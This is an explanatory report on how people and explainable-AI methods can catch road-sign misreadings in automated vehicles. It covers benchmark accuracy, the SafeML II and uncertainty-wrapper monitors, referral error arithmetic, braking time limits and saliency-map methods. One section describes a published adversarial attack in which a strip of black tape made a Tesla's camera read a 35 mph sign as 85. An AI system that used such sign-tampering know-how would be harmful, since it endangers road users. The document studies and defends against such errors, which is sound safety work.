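# Human Checks and Explainable AI as Safeguards for Road-Sign Recognition in Automated Vehicles

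## How a vehicle reads road signs and where people can check it

Traffic sign recognition is software that finds a road sign in a camera image and assigns it a meaning, such as "speed limit 60". By 2012, carmakers offered it in new mid-range and high-end cars, but often for only a small selection of signs, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues noted in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). An ordinary car shows the result on the dashboard, while a driverless vehicle can use it to help set the speed. The software learns its categories from labelled photographs, and it sometimes gets a sign wrong.

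Engineers and policymakers often propose two safeguards against errors in road-sign recognition. One is a human-in-the-loop check, in which a person must confirm, correct or reject what the machine perceived. The other is explainable AI, in which the system gives some account of why it read a sign as it did, so that an engineer, driver or passenger can catch a mistake. Whether either makes driving safer depends on where the error arises, who could notice it and how much time that person has.

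### From camera image to change of speed

When a car approaches a sign lowering the limit from 100 km/h to 60, its forward camera is taking perhaps 25 pictures a second. The software must first detect the sign by finding the part of the picture that contains it. Carlton and Eshete (2023) describe a typical order of work in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, a thesis that applies the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST to this function. The software separates or adjusts colours, selects regions that may contain a sign, and passes them to a classifier. Detection is difficult because signs can be very small in the picture. In the German recordings that Stallkamp and colleagues used, the camera frame measured 1360 by 1024 pixels and the smallest signs 15 by 15, roughly one six-thousandth of the picture.

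Next, a neural network classifies the cropped patch. It scores each category it was trained on, and the highest-scoring category becomes the reading. A plain classifier always returns one of these categories, even if the patch shows an advertisement or a sign from another country. Since the car films each sign over many frames, designers can have the system combine several readings before accepting one.

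The system may then compare the reading with a digital map that stores the legal limit for each stretch of road. Carlton and Eshete list an international standard for such map data as something that could assist sign recognition. A map helps when a lorry hides the sign, but it gives the wrong limit where roadworks have changed it since the last update. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which source the system follows when the two disagree.

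Finally, the planning software turns the accepted limit into a target speed. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, slowing from 100 to 60 km/h takes between five and six seconds and about 125 metres. To be within the limit when it reaches the sign, the car must therefore read the sign while it is still far away and small in the camera image. A late reading is of very little use at a stop sign, but it still has some use for a speed limit, which remains in force after the sign.

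### How readings go wrong

The software can misread a sign in three ways. It can miss a 60 sign, so the car continues at 100. It can detect a sign that is not there, for instance by mistaking a speed sticker on the back of a lorry for one, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Or it can detect a real sign but give it the wrong meaning, such as 80 instead of 60, and at 80 the car has 78% more kinetic energy than at 60. A reviewer who goes through the readings can catch a wrong number but not a missed sign, because a missed sign produces no reading.

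Most misreadings have ordinary causes. Paint fades, and branches, snow or other vehicles cover part of the sign. Rain, fog, low sun and darkness degrade the image. Distance makes the digits too small, and motion blurs them. A foreign or new sign design may resemble nothing in the training data. The software can also recognise a sign correctly but miss that it applies to other traffic, such as a limit for the exit lane next to a motorway or for lorries only. This is still a misreading, because the sign's meaning is wrong for this vehicle.

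Adversarial alteration is the only deliberate cause of misread signs. Someone changes a sign or its image to make the classifier err, often so slightly that people don't notice. Both safeguards can struggle to catch these changes. The classifier may return the wrong answer with a high score, so nothing flags the reading as doubtful, and a person who sees only the sign may find nothing unusual about it.

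### Who is available to check

With driver assistance, the system steers or controls speed while a human driver is responsible for watching the road. An automated driving system does all of the driving within stated conditions, such as certain roads in good weather, and no human driver has to watch. The engineering standard SAE J3016 uses a finer scale, from level 0 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Carlton and Eshete observe that the role of sign recognition changes along this scale, from displaying the sign on the dashboard to identifying and responding to it.

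With driver assistance, the driver can in principle check the car's reading of a sign. The review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes a typical arrangement in which the display shows the sign and the car gives a visual and audible warning when it exceeds the limit. A driver who has seen the real sign can disregard a wrong display. In a vehicle with an automated driving system, nobody may have seen the sign. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat must take over on request, but a misreading with a high confidence score triggers no request. At level 4, the seat may be empty, so the remaining human check is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the vehicle still does the driving.

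### The German benchmark

Much of what researchers know about the accuracy of sign classifiers comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, released in 2011. It holds 51,839 images in 43 classes, though the organisers' paper gives 51,840. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads and labelled 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left more than 1,700 physical signs, with each image cropped to the sign and a narrow margin around it.

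A committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. The best human subject reached 99.22%, and the average over all subjects was 98.84%. A leaderboard kept by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which organised the competition, lists a later network at 99.71%.

People do not always read signs more accurately than the machine, and the ranking depends on the test images. On speed limits, the committee scored 99.47% and the best person 98.32%. More than 70% of that person's mistakes were on speed-limit signs, mostly small ones with illegible digits. In an earlier round of the competition, which used other test images, people did better. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports 99.81% for people and 98.98% for the best entry.

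People and networks also failed on different pictures, which is the better argument for a human check. A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. Half of its images were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally have no trouble recognising that shape, or with the reflections and graffiti that caused a few of the other errors. A person could therefore catch some of the committee's errors if shown the right pictures. Speed limits are harder to check because both people and most of the algorithms mainly confused them with other speed limits, so a wrong answer tends to look plausible.

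The remaining half a percent is an error rate for classification alone, not the rate at which a car misreads signs. The benchmark doesn't test detection. Every image contains one sign, so a classifier can neither miss a sign nor invent one. Stallkamp and colleagues cite an older system for 48 signs whose classifier erred in fewer than 9% of cases, while the whole system, including detection, achieved only 85.3%. A companion benchmark does test detection, on road scenes that contain zero to six signs each, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*. But it has only 900 images, and its annotations cover only four categories of sign, as *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* points out.

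The selection of images also makes the test easier for the machine. The recordings contain no night driving, and the dataset leaves out the rarest classes and any sign in view for less than 1.2 seconds (30 images at 25 frames a second). With 30 images per sign, the whole test set shows only about 421 different signs. Even a perfect score on 421 randomly chosen signs would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.7%.

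The benchmark scores single images, whereas a car films each sign many times as it passes. Pooling those images could correct the misreading of the overexposed right-of-way sign, or it could produce the same error on every pass in the same light. The score also counts all mistakes equally, so reading a 30 as an 80 lowers it no more than confusing two warning signs. Estimating the error rate on the road would require different data: how many signs a vehicle meets per kilometre, how many it still misreads after pooling and map comparison, and what it does next.

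### Recognition in 2026

A much larger test gave less encouraging results. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged existing datasets and other internet sources into TS-1M, a collection of 1,267,558 images in 454 categories from many countries. Roughly 293,000 of these are altered copies, for instance blurred or brightened, and the team kept each copy in the same set, training or test, as its original. The team then compared 19 models. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions, was the most accurate in the main comparison. The table compares it with the baseline, an older standard network called ResNet50.

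| Test within TS-1M | ResNet50, % correct | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| Categories with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8 | 92.9 |
| Crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7 | 93.1 |
| Datasets and regions left out of training (average) | 89.0 | 93.5 |

The main figure slightly overstates the models' performance because common signs dominate it. When every category counts equally, CLIP recognises an average of 90.8% of the images in each category. LLaVA, which couples image recognition to a language model, did better than CLIP, reaching 97.0% when the researchers supplied descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule in both training and use. But LLaVA is much slower. In the team's timing test, it processed eight images a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP.

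The last row of the table covers tests on unfamiliar designs. In one of these tests, Zhao and colleagues removed all German images from the training data and tested the models on the German benchmark. The best of the 19 models scored 95.0%, while networks trained on German signs have exceeded 99%. The comparison is rough because the models had 454 categories to choose from instead of 43, but one would expect a lower score on unfamiliar designs.

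TS-1M shares the main limitation of its German predecessor, as its makers acknowledge. Both test only the classification of single images, without detection or a vehicle. The makers of TS-1M also ran a field experiment, in which a test vehicle with laser scanners and eight cameras drove a route of about 1.4 km on a university campus. CLIP classified the signs the system detected, LLaVA wrote a sentence about the rule behind each, and other software placed them on a three-dimensional map. The resulting list contains 34 registered signs, including parking signs, pedestrian crossings and limits of 15 and 25 km/h.

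The list provides little evidence about errors on the road, because Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it or count of missed signs, and do not report that the readings influenced the driving. It does include a small example of how a sign's meaning can change after classification. Two signs have the category "No Parking", but the generated rule also prohibits stopping. The TS-1M category system separates these two prohibitions, so at least one of the outputs is imprecise.

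### Where a person can step in

People can first check the system before release. Carlton and Eshete assign this work to testing and validation specialists, who look for defects and record expected and actual results. They have time, and they can hold back or repair a faulty model for every vehicle at once, but the number of errors to examine is a problem. CLIP's error rate on TS-1M amounts to about 10,900 misclassified images, all of which already had correct labels.

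While the vehicle is driving, a driver, a passenger or a remote operator can correct an individual reading. In a vehicle without an attentive driver, the system must refer doubtful readings to a person instead of acting on them. To do this it needs a signal of doubt, which methods such as SafeML II derive from the statistical distance between incoming images and training images. The time available for a correction varies widely. Stallkamp and colleagues captured between about 5 and 250 images of each sign as they drove past, which took 0.2 to 10 seconds at their frame rate.

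After an incident, investigators and the manufacturer can reconstruct what the software read and change the software for the rest of the fleet. This can prevent a similar crash later, but it comes too late to prevent the first. Carlton and Eshete recommend that users and the public be able to report incidents immediately.

Explanations have to suit the person who receives them. An engineer who wants to know whether the network relied on the digits or on the background can study hundreds of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. An occupant has a second or two, and needs a short message ("slowing down, limit 60") and a way to intervene. An investigator needs a record from the time of the event, with the image, the reading, its score and the map value. An explanation generated afterwards may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not reflect what produced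 the output.

Public demand for information is a weak guide to what helps. In a survey by Carlton and Eshete, 64.2% of respondents wanted to understand the AI risks of sign recognition, and 57.2% said product specifications would make them more comfortable with adopting it. That comfort could do harm if it adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

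### From misreading to harm

For a check or an explanation to prevent an injury, five things have to happen in order. For the sign that lowers the limit to 60, they look like this:

1. A misreading occurs: the software reads 80.
2. Somebody notices it, or monitoring software does.
3. A correction arrives in time, before the car reaches the bend or the crossing that the limit protects.
4. The vehicle behaves differently and slows to 60.
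5. The lower speed averts harm that would otherwise have followed.

The sequence is the same for pre-release checks and investigations, except for what "in time" means. For a pre-release check, it means before the model is used on the road, and for an investigation, it means before the next vehicle encounters a similar sign.

The safeguard works only if every step succeeds, so its overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step. Suppose that a misreading would lead to a crash if nobody intervened, and that each of the four steps after it succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it. The safeguard then prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of such crashes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good result at one step, such as a high share of test subjects who spot a wrong sign on a screen, does not mean that the whole safeguard works well. A correction can also have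 no effect through no one's fault. If the car reads 80 while traffic holds it at 50, even an instant correction does not change its speed or the outcome.

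## How referring a doubtful sign to a person could reduce risk

The idea of referring doubtful cases to a person is older than automated vehicles. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which compares methods for passing uncertain decisions to human experts, traces it to Chow's rejection rule, under which a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is too low. On the road, referral helps only if the software flags the readings that are likely to be wrong and someone better able to read the sign responds before the car has to act.

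### How SafeML II decides when to ask

*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeML II, a form of referral for sign recognition. It runs alongside the classifier and needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. It compares new camera images with the training images, on the assumption that a classifier is least reliable on images unlike those it learned from.

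Engineers do part of the work before the car drives. They train a classifier and keep it only if it is accurate enough, for which the team suggests more than 95%. Each training image is 30 by 30 pixels, so it has 900 brightness values for each of the colours red, green and blue. For every class of sign, the engineers store the distribution of these values as an empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of training images in which a pixel is no brighter than a given level.

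On the road, the software collects new images in a buffer, classifies them and computes the same curves for them. It then measures how far the new curves lie from the stored curves of the predicted class. If the classifier outputs "60", the software compares the new curves with those from the training images of the 60 sign, whatever the real sign was.

The team tried several measures of distance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves. If a given pixel is darker than level 100 in 40% of the training images but 90% of the buffered ones, and the curves are nowhere further apart, the distance is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the area between the curves, so it also reflects differences that are small at each level but add up.

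A few images can differ from the training set by chance. SafeML II therefore uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data (1,000 times in the team's test) to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one measured. This share is the p-value, and the software keeps a distance only if its p-value is below 0.05. A low p-value indicates a real difference between the new images and the training images, but that difference may be harmless. For example, a sign at dusk is darker than most training images but can still be legible.

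From the remaining distances the software derives a confidence level and compares it with a threshold that a safety expert has set. There are three possible outcomes:

- Confidence is above the threshold. The system accepts the reading and stores a report.
- Confidence is slightly below it. The system gathers more images, or consults nearby vehicles, satellite positioning or a stored map.
- Confidence is far below it. The system asks the driver to decide.

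For cars without a steering wheel, Aslansefat and colleagues suggest that someone in a control centre take over. Remote driving demands much more of the person and the data link than a question about a sign does.

### What the SafeML II test measured

The team trained a neural network on the German benchmark, and it classified 97.97% of the test images correctly. They then examined the 60 km/h sign, which had 1,410 training images and 450 test images. The network classified 435 of the 450 correctly, or 96.67% (the paper gives 0.9655). The buffer held 15 images.

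For this sign, the distances were largest in the middle of the image, where the digits are. The p-value filter removed most of the differences in the background. For five safety-critical classes, the team also used the distances to estimate the network's accuracy and compared the estimates with its true accuracy. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them. Another distance did better for the crossroads warning, and an older statistical bound for the give-way sign.

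Referral requires the system to pick out the 15 wrong readings among 450, which is harder than estimating the accuracy of a whole class. Aslansefat and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 the system would have sent to a person, or how many of the 435 correct readings. No human reviewer took part, so the only evidence of how well a person would do is the team's impression that someone could recognise one of the misread signs "with careful observation". They assume that the driver has enough time to decide, concede that SafeML II cannot be used in some cases where time is short, and leave the question of how much reaction time is needed to future research.

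The description of the threshold is also inconsistent. The system accepts a reading when *confidence* is high in the account of the method, but when the *distance* exceeds the threshold in the account of the results. Taken literally, the second version would have the system accept readings of the images that least resemble the training data. Both accounts were presumably meant to refer to confidence, because the method treats a large distance as a warning. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the approach to quantum machine learning, likewise describes SafeML as calling for human intervention when the data have shifted. It adds that tuning the threshold remains a challenge, although automatic methods exist.

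### Later monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies runtime monitors to aircraft landing by camera, distinguishes between monitoring whether a system is operating in its intended conditions, detecting statistically unusual inputs, and detecting inputs that lead to failures. SafeML II detects unusual inputs, but for referral it matters whether the reading is wrong. The software may correctly read an unusual image, such as a 60 sign flecked with snow, and misread an ordinary-looking 80.

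*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from the SafeML group, does without the human reviewer. It simulates a platoon, a line of automated vehicles closely following a human-driven lead vehicle. When SafeML flags a sign image as unfamiliar, a Bayesian network (a model that combines the probabilities of connected events) combines the flag with speed, distance and sensor quality. In one case, the classifier misclassified a 30 sign as 60 while the vehicle was doing 40. With the flag set, the network's most probable state was a critical perception failure, at 54%, which calls for a fallback such as simpler cruise control. With no flag and a speed below the supposed limit, the most probable state was "fully safe", at 42%.

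In the ten cases the study lists with the monitor in use, the monitor flagged all six wrong readings but also two of the four correct ones. Ten selected cases cannot establish an error rate, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor sometimes misses a misreading. They consider the false alarms harmless because the vehicle only becomes more cautious. If each alarm went to a person instead, it would take up that person's time and attention.

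The "uncertainty wrapper", which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, also with sign recognition as the example, directly estimates how likely a reading is to be wrong. In later versions, a decision tree uses factors such as rain or fog to sort driving situations into groups with similar error rates. Engineers then use images with known labels to calculate an upper limit on the probability of error in each group, and the wrapper applies that limit to each new reading. This limit is a much better basis for referral than a distance between pixel distributions.

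In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to several images of the same sign. They used the training part of the German benchmark because the test part contains no image series. (The SafeML II test used the test part, so its buffer did not reproduce a car's approach to one sign.) The team added nine kinds of defects to the images, including rain, a dirty sign and a steamed-up lens, based on German weather records. They then combined the readings from each series of images by vote.

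The classifier misclassified 7.89% of single images. Voting lowered the average error rate to 5.57%, and the rate fell to 3.69% by the tenth image, though voting made no difference for the first two. This supports SafeML II's middle option of gathering more data, which may make it unnecessary to ask a person.

Additional images help less than they would if their errors were independent, because dirt on a sign or haze affects one image after another. Two independent readings that each had a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time. Groß and colleagues found that assuming independence made the estimates badly overconfident. Their wrapper accounts for how well the readings agree. In 65.9% of cases, it could put the probability of error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% statistical confidence. A designer would look in the remaining third for readings to refer to a person.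 But the defects were artificial, and the images still contained only cropped signs.

Groß, Adler and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a system can accept more uncertainty when the driving situation carries less risk, which improves performance. By that reasoning, a system would refer a doubtful 30 sign outside a school to a person more readily than a doubtful 120 sign on an empty motorway. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add current environmental conditions to the uncertainty estimate. Their case study is object detection in automated valet parking rather than sign recognition.

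### When referral lowers the error rate

Even a good monitor refers some correct readings, and the reviewer can spoil them. A short formula shows when the check helps on balance. Let *p* be the share of readings that are wrong. The monitor refers a share *d* of the wrong readings and a share *f* of the right ones. A person answers a share *u* of all referrals in time, and where the answer comes late, the machine's reading stays in force. When the answer is in time, the reviewer fails to correct a wrong reading with probability *a* and turns a right reading into a wrong one with probability *b*. The error rate after referral is then:

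*p* × [1 − *d* × *u* × (1 − *a*)] + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *u* × *b*

The part before the plus sign represents the misreadings that remain. The reviewer can remove a misreading only if the monitor refers the sign and the reviewer answers correctly and in time. The part after the plus sign represents the new errors the reviewer introduces.

This example uses 10,000 readings and the invented values *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, *u* = 1, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02. The machine misreads 100 signs. The monitor refers 80 of them, and the reviewer corrects 72. The monitor also refers 495 of the 9,900 correct readings, and the reviewer wrongly changes about 10. The remaining errors are 20 misreadings that nobody reviewed, 8 that the reviewer failed to correct and about 10 that the reviewer introduced. The total is about 38, so the error rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0038.

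The check has no net benefit if the reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct. With the other values unchanged, this happens at *b* = 0.145, and above that the check adds more errors than it removes. In general, the break-even value of *b* is [*p* × *d* × (1 − *a*)] / [(1 − *p*) × *f*]. This value doesn't depend on the share of answers that arrive in time, so late answers reduce the benefit but don't make the check harmful. If only half the answers arrive in time, 69 errors remain instead of 38.

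The 14.5% break-even limit may be harder to meet than it looks. The best person in the German benchmark misread only 1.68% of the speed-limit images, but that figure covers all the images, whereas a monitor would refer many of the dark, dirty or distant ones. The limit also depends on the software's accuracy. If the software misreads only one sign in a thousand and the other values stay the same, the limit drops to 1.4%. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of the correct readings referred to them would then raise the number of errors per 10,000 signs from 10 to about 13. As the classifier improves, the reviewer has to make fewer mistakes or the monitor has to refer fewer correct readings.

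The threshold affects both *d* and *f*. A more sensitive monitor catches more misreadings but also refers more correct readings. The next table uses the same reviewer as the example and varies only the monitor, again with invented values. Without referral, there would be 100 errors.

| Monitor | Wrong readings referred | Right readings referred | Referrals per 10,000 signs | Errors left per 10,000 signs |
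|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 50% | 1% | 149 | 57 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 575 | 38 |
| More sensitive | 95% | 30% | 3,065 | 74 |

The most sensitive monitor catches nearly every misreading, but it still leaves almost twice as many errors as the middle one because the reviewer changes 59 correct readings to wrong ones. It also refers almost a third of signs to the reviewer. A study that reported only the share of misreadings caught would rank this monitor first.

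By the same arithmetic, referring a single reading to this reviewer lowers the chance of error only if the machine's reading has more than about a 2.2% chance of being wrong. For most cases in the test by Groß and colleagues, the upper limit on that chance is 0.72%, so the car should act on them without referral. The 2026 comparison of referral methods also includes a penalty for each review, so the chance of error must be even higher to justify referral.

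The formula makes simplifications that could change the result. It counts every error equally, as the benchmark score does, omits missed signs, and treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed. In the example, the machine was right in about six of every seven referrals, which could encourage automation bias and so raise *a*. A remote reviewer may also see only the same poor camera image that misled the software, whereas a driver can look at the sign itself.

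### The time limit

The example assumes that every answer arrives in time. If a sign becomes legible at 60 m, a car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) passes it about 3.8 seconds later. At 100 km/h, the car passes it after 2.2 seconds. Filling a buffer of 15 images at 25 images a second takes 0.6 seconds of that time. The rest has to cover the monitor's calculation, the request, the person's reaction and answer, and any braking.

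Braking takes up much of that time. Suppose the sign lowers the limit from 35 to 25 mph and the car must slow to the new limit by the time it reaches the sign. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 30 m to slow down, which leaves 1.9 seconds before braking must begin, or 1.3 seconds once the buffer has filled. For a stop sign, the same gentle braking takes 61 m, which leaves no time to ask anyone. If the car brakes twice as hard, the driver or remote reviewer again has at most 1.9 seconds, including the time the buffer takes to fill.

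Few people can turn to a screen, understand a question and answer it in the time available. A driver who is already watching the road is more likely to manage it, but may not need to be asked. Longer notice helps. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted faster with 4 seconds' notice than with 7, but took over less well.

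The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as its reading of a sign is uncertain. At 20 mph, it takes 6.7 seconds to cover the same 60 m. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a vehicle that drives on a track marked with cones and reduces its motor speed when its classifier is uncertain. On a course with irregular or fallen cones, the commanded motor speed often dropped to near zero. Slowing that much may be acceptable on a closed track, but on a busy road it would endanger the traffic behind. A moderate reduction in speed could at least keep a doubtful speed limit from causing harm while the car waits for more images or a person's answer.

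The time limit largely disappears where a car can stop and wait. If it is standing at the entrance to a closed road, or at a sign that may forbid entry, a remote reviewer can take a minute to look at several images. Nearly all referrals are then answered in time, probably with fewer mistakes, but the car is delayed and may hold up other vehicles. Waiting suits signs that govern whether a vehicle may proceed from a particular point, but not motorway speed limits, because stopping there could be more dangerous than driving at the wrong speed. It also doesn't help if the software misreads a stop sign with high confidence, because nothing then prompts the car to stop and refer the sign to a reviewer.

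### Showing an occupant the reason for an action

Referral fails when the software misreads a sign but doesn't flag it as doubtful. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose a safeguard that could still work in that case. They describe a car that misreads an altered 35 mph sign as 85 and speeds up. They argue that if the dashboard showed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" as the car approached the sign, a passenger or backup driver might understand what was happening and press an emergency stop button. Without the message, an ordinary person might not know why the car was accelerating, because the change to the sign is hard to see.

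This argument rests on a case, and the authors did not test it with people. The security company McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that the company's researchers began with a classifier and a webcam in the laboratory, then tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars had Tesla's "hardware pack 1", with a Mobileye camera system and EyeQ3 chip. The researchers started with four stickers on a 35 mph sign and gradually removed them. Eventually, a single piece of black tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long, which extended the middle stroke of the 3, was enough to make the system read 85.

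The car then accelerated, but only if the driver double-tapped a lever to engage the cruise control, which could take its set speed from the sign. The testers braked well before the car reached 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* nevertheless reported that both models "sped up 50 miles per hour". A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear to make the same mistake, although McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not appear to read speed signs.

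Several details weaken the McAfee case as evidence for displaying a reason. Atakishiyev and colleagues call the car a self-driving vehicle, but its cruise control was driver assistance, which requires an attentive driver. The car's display already showed the misread limit of 85, so the proposed message would have added only that the car was accelerating because of it. McAfee's researchers knew about the tape and expected the error, so their braking in time is little evidence of how an unsuspecting driver would react, and even less of how a passenger reading a newspaper would.

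The message can prevent harm only if the occupant looks at the display within a few seconds and knows that 85 is wrong. They could know this from the sign, the road or memory. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered. If the occupant still read it as 35, the different number on the display could alert them. Mobileye, however, told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a human too. In that case, the sign would appear to match the display, and the occupant could recognise the mistake only from the surroundings.

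Misreading a 35 mph sign as 85 is an unusually easy error to notice, because an 85 mph limit is implausible on most roads with a 35 sign. In its laboratory work, McAfee also got its own classifier to read 35 as 45. Few passengers would find the message "The speed limit is 45 mph, accelerating" odd unless they had read the sign themselves. The message shows how the software read the sign, but occupants need independent knowledge of the limit to judge whether that reading is correct.

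The occupant must also trust that knowledge more than they trust the car, and have a suitable control within reach. A driver can brake lightly or switch off the cruise control. A passenger with only an emergency stop button can't make such a small correction, and stopping could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic. Delay also increases the danger. If the car accelerates from 35 mph at 2 metres per second squared, after three seconds it is doing about 48 mph and has nearly twice the kinetic energy.

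Finally, the message has to be true. In the Teslas, sign recognition passed a number to the cruise control, so displaying that number would show what caused the acceleration. Atakishiyev and colleagues focus mainly on end-to-end driving, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into steering and speed commands. Such a model may contain no separate sign reading to display, and another model may have to generate the explanation. When the team prompted the video model Video-LLaVA to explain why a simulated car had driven through a red light, its output was that the light was turning green. An occupant who believed such a false explanation would have less reason to intervene than one who saw none.

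Software could catch the jump from 35 to 85 without a person by comparing the reading with the map or the type of road, and it could hold the old speed until it resolves the conflict. In response to the McAfee test, Mobileye similarly said that autonomous vehicles would support their cameras with crowdsourced maps and other data. An attentive occupant could help most where the map is out of date, provided that they have seen the sign.

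## Computer tests of explanations for sign classifiers

A false explanation can mislead an engineer as well as a passenger, but the engineer has time to test it. Researchers can use computer tests to check whether an explanation accurately describes how the classifier reached its reading, and whether changing the classifier based on that explanation reduces misreadings. Both checks are necessary because an accurate explanation does not by itself correct misreadings.

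### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Many saliency maps for sign classifiers come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. Grad-CAM relies on how a convolutional network converts an image into a stack of coarse grids, called channels or feature maps. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a curved stroke, appears at each position. The network uses these channels to compute a score for every class of sign.

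To explain the reading "60", the software first calculates the gradient of the "60" score with respect to each value in the channels. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients within a channel gives the channel's weight:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the class score, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of positions in the grid. The software then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

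map = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ)

Finally, it stretches the small grid over the photograph and shows high values in warm colours.

Suppose a network has only two channels of two rows and two columns. The gradients in channel 1 are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so its weight is 0.2. Those in channel 2 are −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.1, so its weight is −0.1. With these invented numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

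| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The map marks the left half of the picture. It leaves the bottom right blank, although the pattern there counted strongly against "60". To find out what nearly changed the reading, an engineer would have to look at the negative values separately.

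The map is also coarse. If a network reduces a 32-by-32-pixel image to an 8-by-8 grid, each cell covers 16 pixels, and the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 may fit into one or two cells. More importantly, the map shows where the network found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. A network that misreads 60 as 80 may well rely on the first digit, as it should, and its map would then look as reasonable as the map for a correct reading.

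Developers of sign classifiers nevertheless present such maps as a reason to trust a finished network. In 2025, for instance, the developers of a network for Chinese signs made Grad-CAM maps for eight signs and for noisy, blurred, zoomed and contrast-adjusted copies of them. The maps highlighted symbols and lettering, which the developers took as evidence that the network was reliable. They did not use the maps to change the network, so the maps did not affect its error rate.

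Zhao and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for some of the 19 models they compared on TS-1M. The maps for larger convolutional networks consistently highlighted digits, shapes and the outlines of symbols. The maps for ShuffleNetV2 and MobileViT, two small networks designed for fast computation, often highlighted incomplete or peripheral regions. An engineer could reasonably examine the small networks more closely because of this. But the researchers compared the maps by eye, on selected images, and did not establish whether a poor map predicts a wrong reading.

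### Covering parts of the picture

Unlike Grad-CAM, which needs access to the inside of the network, perturbation methods need only its output, because they change the input and measure how the score changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the picture into patches, covers many random combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and takes each patch's weight as its importance. The explanation therefore describes this sum, which may fit the network badly.

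SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the score for "60" is 0.1 with the whole sign covered, 0.6 with only the digits visible, 0.2 with only the red border visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Uncovering the digits first adds 0.5, and uncovering them after the border adds 0.7, so their average contribution is 0.6. The border adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 0.2. The two contributions add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of patches grows, because 50 patches have about a million billion combinations, so the software uses a sample or an approximation.

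Patches are awkward units for explaining a sign because a patch boundary can cut through a digit. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses shapes instead. Its evaluation includes the German benchmark because the law prescribes which signs are circles and which are triangles. Using shapes makes explanations easier to read but adds a step that can fail. The network that identifies the shapes was right on 99.60% of clean, isolated examples, but on only 77.86% of the parts that the software extracted from images. An explanation based on a misidentified shape could be wrong even if the classifier identified the sign correctly.

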